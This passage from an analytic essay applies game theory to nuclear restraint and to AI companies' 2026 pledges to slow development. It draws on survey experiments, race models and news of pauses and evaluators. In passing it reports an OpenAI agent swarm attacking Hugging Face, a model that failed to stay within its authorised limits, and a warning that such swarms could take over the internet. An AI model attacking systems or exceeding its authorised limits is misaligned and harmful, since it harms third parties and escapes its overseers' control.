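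In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tried to recreate those pressures. As War on the Rocks describes the scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would probably kill another 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war by striking a major Iranian city. Some respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, some about a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and others about a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

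About 59 per cent approved of the nuclear strike, whether it would kill five Iranian civilians or a hundred for each American soldier spared. Scientific American reports 56 per cent at the smaller toll and 48 per cent at the larger, which appear to be the shares who preferred the strike to an invasion. Increasing the civilian deaths per soldier spared twentyfold thus lowered preference for the strike by about eight points and hardly changed approval.

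These answers suggest that two norms are weak. A taboo on the weapon should have kept approval low at both death tolls, and a strong concern for civilians should have made approval fall sharply at the higher one. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's support for protecting noncombatants was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

Supporters of the strike did not necessarily think they were setting morality aside. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that 84 per cent of them held Iran's leaders morally responsible for the deaths. They may have believed this all along, or they may have found it convenient to believe once they had chosen the strike, like the people in Rabin's model who talk themselves out of their scruples. The article also notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff offered no opinion, whereas real officials would probably speak out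 against such an attack.

### Asking in a different way

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, suspected that the original experiment's result came from making respondents choose between killing civilians and losing more soldiers. They repeated a key part of the experiment with several variations. In one, described in OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, people read the story and then said in their own words what they would do as president. Most rejected both of the original options in favour of negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets, and many could not believe that the United States would consider attacking a city full of civilians.

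In other versions, people first answered a question about law or ethics. More than 80 per cent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be targeted, and those who agreed were less likely to approve of the strike. According to UMass Amherst, being asked to think about law and ethics first made people much less likely to approve, whatever they knew or believed.

Spending a few minutes imagining an attack can also change what people think the law allows. *Breaking Bad*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, found that people were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal if they had just considered the Iranian scenario than if they answered the legal question first.

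The re-run is somewhat reassuring about public attitudes, but it mostly concerned the bombing of a city, so it gives better evidence about protecting civilians than about a nuclear taboo. The results also don't suggest that people find such attacks unthinkable, since a person under a taboo wouldn't need a question about ethics to remind her of it. Many respondents seem to hold a moral norm that affects their choice when they think of it but not always when they don't, so restraint may depend a good deal on who is speaking when a government considers an attack.

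### Russian opinion during a war

These American surveys asked about hypothetical wars. In 2021, Smetana and Onderco surveyed Russians about an imaginary conflict with NATO in the Baltics, in which Moscow considered a limited nuclear strike to avoid defeat (*From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud*, 2023). In June 2024, more than two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and after many nuclear threats from Russian politicians, they repeated the question with a representative sample of 1,600 people (*What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*).

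| Strike considered in the scenario | Russians who would agree with it |
|---|---|
| NATO base, asked in 2021 | 28% |
| NATO base in Poland, asked in 2024 | 29% |
| Military target in Ukraine, asked in 2024 | 28% |
| Demonstration over the Black Sea, asked in 2024 | 36% |

Respondents were no more likely to support a strike on Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and no NATO guarantee, than one on a NATO base. This suggests that fear of retaliation wasn't the main reason for refusing, although some respondents may have expected NATO to respond in either case. In the Ukrainian scenario, refusing also meant that Russia would lose Crimea.

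The demonstration over the Black Sea is the most informative case. An explosion over open water would presumably kill few people, if any, so someone who objected only to killing civilians would have little reason to oppose it. Nearly two thirds of the respondents opposed it anyway. They seem to have objected to any use of nuclear weapons, either because they thought it wrong or because they feared what would follow.

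Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Most Russians Oppose Using Nuclear Weapons Ukraine* reports a separate poll that asked Russians directly whether using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine would be justified. Of those polled, 69 per cent said never, 23 per cent said only if the other side used one first, and 3 per cent said it would be. The first group sound like Chloe and the second like companies that play Trigger. If everyone had acted on these answers, about 92 per cent would have rejected the strike on Ukraine in Smetana and Onderco's scenario, where nobody else had used a nuclear weapon, but only 72 per cent did.

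The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the gap between them may not show that people abandoned their principles. A person can also go along with a government's decision that she would not call justified. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about answers of "never" when the question doesn't mention what restraint would require giving up. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, which announces the journal version of the 2024 study, stresses that opinion stayed stable after the invasion. This is reassuring about the effect of threatening speeches, but the respondents had not yet seen anyone carry out such threats.

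### Leaders and the public

One objection to all these surveys is that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Officials do, and they know more about the consequences and have to live with them. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) add in *The Trump Taboo Test* that fictitious scenarios lack the stakes and context of real politics. Earlier studies reviewed in *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) found that elites were strongly averse to nuclear use, even when a nuclear strike offered major military advantages.

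Public attitudes could still matter if leaders respond to them. To find out whether they do, Smetana and colleagues surveyed British members of parliament and American and British government employees who worked on policy. Participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after an Iranian nerve agent attack had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 local civilians. In the scenario, a nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, and a conventional strike had a moderate chance. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public would support a nuclear response, and others read that public support was low.

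When the public favoured the nuclear strike, participants in all three groups were significantly more willing to support it and thought their country more likely to carry it out. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion influenced the British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on the members of parliament or the American employees.

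The first result gives the public surveys some relevance to real decisions and suggests that the officials' restraint is partly a social norm, since a person who would refuse from conviction alone has no reason to change her advice after reading a poll. But the poll covered people's preferences as well as their moral views, so an official might have been thinking of the next election. The participants were also playing the role of national security adviser, a job few of them are likely to have held.

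### A weapon that kills fewer people

Precise, low-yield nuclear weapons would change the payoffs by lowering the number of civilian deaths, whereas Sagan and Valentino's Iranian scenario raised it. A warhead on an American Minuteman III missile has a yield of about 300 kilotons. The B61-12 bomb has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Nukes We Need* (2009), estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people if it used Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 if it used low-yield weapons. Any nuclear weapon would still do terrible damage in a crowded city, and fire and radiation are hard to predict anywhere.

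The effect of less deadly nuclear weapons on a leader's restraint depends on what she objects to. Suppose she values the military result of a strike at 5. On the same scale, her moral objection is 2 for using any nuclear weapon, plus 1 for every 100,000 civilians killed. Her objection to a strike that kills 3 million is 32, so she refuses. Her objection to one that kills 700 is barely above 2, so she orders it. Another leader, whose objection to using any nuclear weapon is 6, refuses both. When nuclear weapons killed millions, both leaders would have refused to use them, so nobody could have told from their choices that their objections differed.

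Larkin and Goddard (2025) draw the same contrast in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*. If the taboo alone prevents nuclear use, the weapon's size and precision make no difference. But someone who wants to reduce harm could argue that a small nuclear strike would kill fewer people than a conventional campaign. They also describe a dispute over whether precise weapons make deterrent threats more credible or nuclear use more likely.

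The prediction from Schelling's convention is less certain. In principle the convention should hold, since a small nuclear explosion crosses the line as plainly as a large one, but the temptation to cross it is greater. Past defenders of the convention raised this concern about the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill people with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. They feared that commanders would be strongly tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this would blur the line. The bomb did not go into production during the Carter administration. Its opponents protected the convention by keeping the temptation to cross the line (T) low. States that build precise weapons have given up that protection and must rely more on the other reasons for restraint.

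### One moral norm against another

The leader who orders the precise strike still cares about civilians, and may even cite that concern as her reason. Larkin and Goddard use the term "contestation" for this kind of dispute over which of several moral norms should govern a case. They think it is most intense when a new technology or situation makes people uncertain. "Breaking point" is then a poor description, because the leader decides that using this weapon is not wrong, rather than that the gain is worth doing wrong.

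Each side in a dispute over a weapon can use the other's principles. In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on weapons of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that this was a moral reason to develop more precise weapons. People campaigning to ban nuclear weapons today face a similar reply. They call the weapons inhumane and indiscriminate, but someone who believes a new bomb is neither can accept that criticism of older ones and still support the new one. An argument based on a weapon's harm may persuade more people than a bare prohibition, but it gives them less reason to hold back once engineers have reduced the harm.

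In *Most humane of all weapons*, Goddard finds a precedent for nuclear planning in the history of American airpower. Goddard argues that the air forces first committed themselves to precision bombing, and that this strengthened the norm of sparing civilians. The usual account is that a growing belief in sparing civilians led the air forces to adopt precision bombing. If nuclear planners follow the path Goddard describes, precision could become the moral standard for judging their weapons, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons would matter less.

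A convention could in principle form around the new line, just as two mining companies could stop at the old wall instead of the tree line. But it would be much harder to keep, because other governments can tell that an explosion was nuclear but would have to take the attacker's word for how few people it was meant to kill.

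## Limits on AI when the gains from breaking them grow

A government that promised to use only precise nuclear weapons would be asking others to trust its account of the damage. AI companies ask for similar trust when they say they are slowing down, because outsiders see little of how they build their systems. The gains from going ahead can also change within months. Whether the companies' restraint would survive such a change depends on which game they are playing and why they hold back.

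### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

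Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the team behind can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. It can expect almost *s* − *d* if it overtakes the leader by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't choose a safety level above *d*/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.8.

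In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger, and so can information about capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Seeing a rival's conduct helped both companies on the hill hold back, but seeing how close a rival is to winning can have the opposite effect.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that favour cooperation between developers. Each condition corresponds to a number in the hill example.

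| Condition | What it means on the hill |
|---|---|
| High trust | A high *p*, the probability that the rival holds back |
| Shared upside | More than 4 when both hold back |
| Low exposure | More than 0 for holding back alone |
| Low advantage | A lower T |
| Shared downside | Less than 2 when both go ahead |

They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. This would help two companies that think T is 5 when it is 3, but not two that correctly think it is 5.

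### Assurance or temptation

Losing control of an AI system could harm the company that built it as well as everyone else. Suppose that once either of two developers goes ahead, this danger has an expected cost of D to each of them, meaning the probability of disaster multiplied by the harm. The table then becomes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | −D, T − D |
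| **Go ahead** | T − D, −D | 2 − D, 2 − D |

If its rival holds back, a developer does best to hold back too when D is greater than T − 4. If the rival goes ahead, the developer faces the danger whatever it does, and going ahead is better by 2. At T = 5 and D = 2, going ahead alone is worth 3, less than the 4 from both holding back. The developers are then in the assurance form, and each needs to be two thirds sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. At T = 8, D would have to exceed 4 for holding back to remain the best response to a rival that does the same.

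Much of the dispute over racing concerns the sizes of D and T. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Katzke and Futerman's argument that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance form, because a race makes great-power war and loss of control much more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the opposite view, that a country such as the United States should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. That view usually assumes the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AI gave no such advantage, T would be lower and losing the race would be much less frightening.

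Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose losing control would cost each of them 40. D is then 2 for a developer that puts the probability at 5 per cent and 0.4 for one that puts it at 1 per cent. At T = 5, the more worried developer is willing to hold back if its rival does, but the other isn't. If each knows the other's estimate, both go ahead, as on the hill when only one company is tempted.

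*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition pushes firms to deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. In the table, for example, when D is 3, each developer gets −1 if both go ahead, but one that held back alone would get −3. The paper also finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage unstable. Reciprocity on the hill also becomes unstable once people can foresee the last round.

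*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* considers two states that can differ in capability. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four situations that result. Both states may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. According to the article, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips.

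*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI systems, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If this classification is right, developers may be playing both games at once, and could match each other's safety inspections while still racing to train stronger models.

### Pledges with conditions

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic holds back therefore depends partly on its rivals. Its leaders may still have convictions, since someone who cares about consequences may see no point in stopping if a less careful company would then take the lead, like the director who blasts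 at T = 3 once her rival has started.

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace. A sceptical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, describes Anthropic's pledge at the time as applying only if every rival did the same. Each additional rival that such a pledge depends on makes the company less likely to have to keep it.

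Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever others did, but left limits on speed to be coordinated with others.

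Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too, according to Financial Express's *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). This is what we would expect from two companies in the assurance form when one moves first in public. But an evaluator can watch a training run without delaying it much, so the exchange is weak evidence about what either company would do if holding back meant giving up a lot.

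Evaluators may also be good for business. Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff can thus make restraint profitable, as customers on the hill could by paying more for ore from companies that don't blast. A company that adopts a practice for this reason may drop it when recruits stop asking about it.

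Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and so draws others into the race. Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds the field up.

### Holding back alone

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, which, if true, means it wasn't relying on a convention.

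OpenAI did have strong reasons of its own. In July a swarm of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A second attack could bring lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Few customers would want such a model, so commercial interest is enough to explain the decision. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

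Anthropic's delay of its next model is a clearer case of a company holding back while a rival went ahead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large dataset, from November to January. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

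So Anthropic was willing to lose at least six weeks without waiting for Google to do the same. Self-interest could still explain much of this. Anthropic delayed partly to protect the new model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and that are among the company's most valuable property. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used only 27 per cent of it to serve paying customers. The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things, so slower development could raise profits.

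Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule, but it accepts that there was a delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. Whatever its motive, Anthropic was willing to give up at least that much time, but nobody can infer from this what it would do if it had to wait a year.

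Some delays weren't voluntary, though an outsider who saw only the release dates could have mistaken them for restraint. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared a lull in AI development to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Earlier that summer, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the American government had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

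### Asking for a limit together

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacked the tools to slow AI development, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,293 signatures two days later, and Notebookcheck lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories.

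The letter showed people at each company that many of their rivals' staff wanted a way to slow down, though it didn't commit anyone to doing so. Like the poll in San Diego, it could help developers in the assurance form change course together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, companies that all wanted to slow down would still need a way to detect breaches and penalize them.

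In September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord may therefore have created some of the expectations that a social norm needs, since a company that now turned evaluators away would be departing from something its competitors had publicly accepted. Such an expectation is harder to find for speed. President Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

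The United States and China have also begun a dialogue on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either to hold back. Amodei wants to cooperate with China while keeping controls on the chips it can buy. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) that the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang calls this contradictory. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they may think that pacing on American terms means accepting the 0 in the table.

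### Which payoffs are moving

Expected revenue is raising T. Anthropic has told investors that its potential market is worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) cites this figure in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as a reason to doubt that the company should set the pace. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). For governments that expect the leader in AI to dominate the others, the gain is also strategic.

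Holding back alone may also be getting harder. Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI could spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in, and a company in that position can't easily wait while competitors sell newer models. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that buy from the two companies are already uneasy about talk of pacing.

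Faster progress also increases how much a company loses by delaying for a fixed time. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that rate, a six-week delay means giving up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did the year before.

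Incidents raise D, which works against these pressures. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that believes this has a selfish reason to be careful, and liability for the damage would strengthen that reason. But an incident can also raise T, because an attack that makes a company more cautious may also show a defence ministry what such a system could do for it.

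The same event can thus affect two developers differently. A developer that blames the Hugging Face attack on AI in general will raise its estimate of D, while one that blames it on OpenAI's carelessness may not. Amodei was arguing against the latter view when he urged every company to act as if the attack had been its own.

### The case against slowing down

Some critics think Anthropic wants rules that would protect its own position. Karpf points out that the company calling for a slower race is winning it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let the leaders write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. These are good reasons to be careful about who writes and enforces a limit, but a rule can help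 an established company and still make everyone safer.

Others fear that a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) argues this in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and the table supports the concern, since the developer that holds back alone does worst. How much a slowdown would help China depends on its length. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up between about a ninth and a quarter of such a lead. A delay of several years would use up all of it unless China slowed down too.

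An unnecessary delay would also harm patients if Amodei is right to expect that AI will help cure most major diseases within a decade. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

### A line that others can see

A convention of restraint would need a line that developers recognise. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed one. When a new Anthropic model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it to help make future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI wants agreed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggests setting the steps partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company could respect either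 line while ignoring the other.

Neither proposal has an obvious stopping place. A wait of 60 days is not very different from one of 50, and perplexity changes by small amounts. A ban on AI that builds its successor without human involvement would be easier to state, but companies could approach that point by giving people less and less to do.

Developers would also need to detect breaches quickly. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside a company can see more, as METR did at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's report because the material was commercially sensitive and might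 have helped others develop AI faster.

OpenAI has decided to publish its progress in perplexity. If other companies did the same, each could see whether its rivals had crossed an agreed threshold. They could also see who was slightly behind, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Publishing is therefore safer after companies have agreed on a limit than before.

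Competition law is another obstacle. Lawfare explains that an American court could treat a coordinated pause as an illegal restriction of output. It describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves, so they may have to choose between a promise that rivals can rely on and one that a court will allow. A law would remove this difficulty, and Amodei thinks only a law could make everyone comply. He also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation can be slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

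### Dangerous or wrong?

A moral norm would require people to agree that going ahead is wrong whatever their rivals do. OpenAI comes closest to this when it says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. It thinks every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But OpenAI objects only to building superintelligence in that way, and it would itself judge whether its methods kept people in control. If it decided they did, it could go ahead without breaking its commitment, just as a leader who objects only to civilian deaths could order a precise nuclear strike.

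Amodei likewise says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. For now he thinks stopping would be undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore has a moral reason to go ahead as well as one to slow down, and his reason to go ahead will seem stronger as China gets closer.

Even some people who want much more restraint would make it depend on what China does. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.
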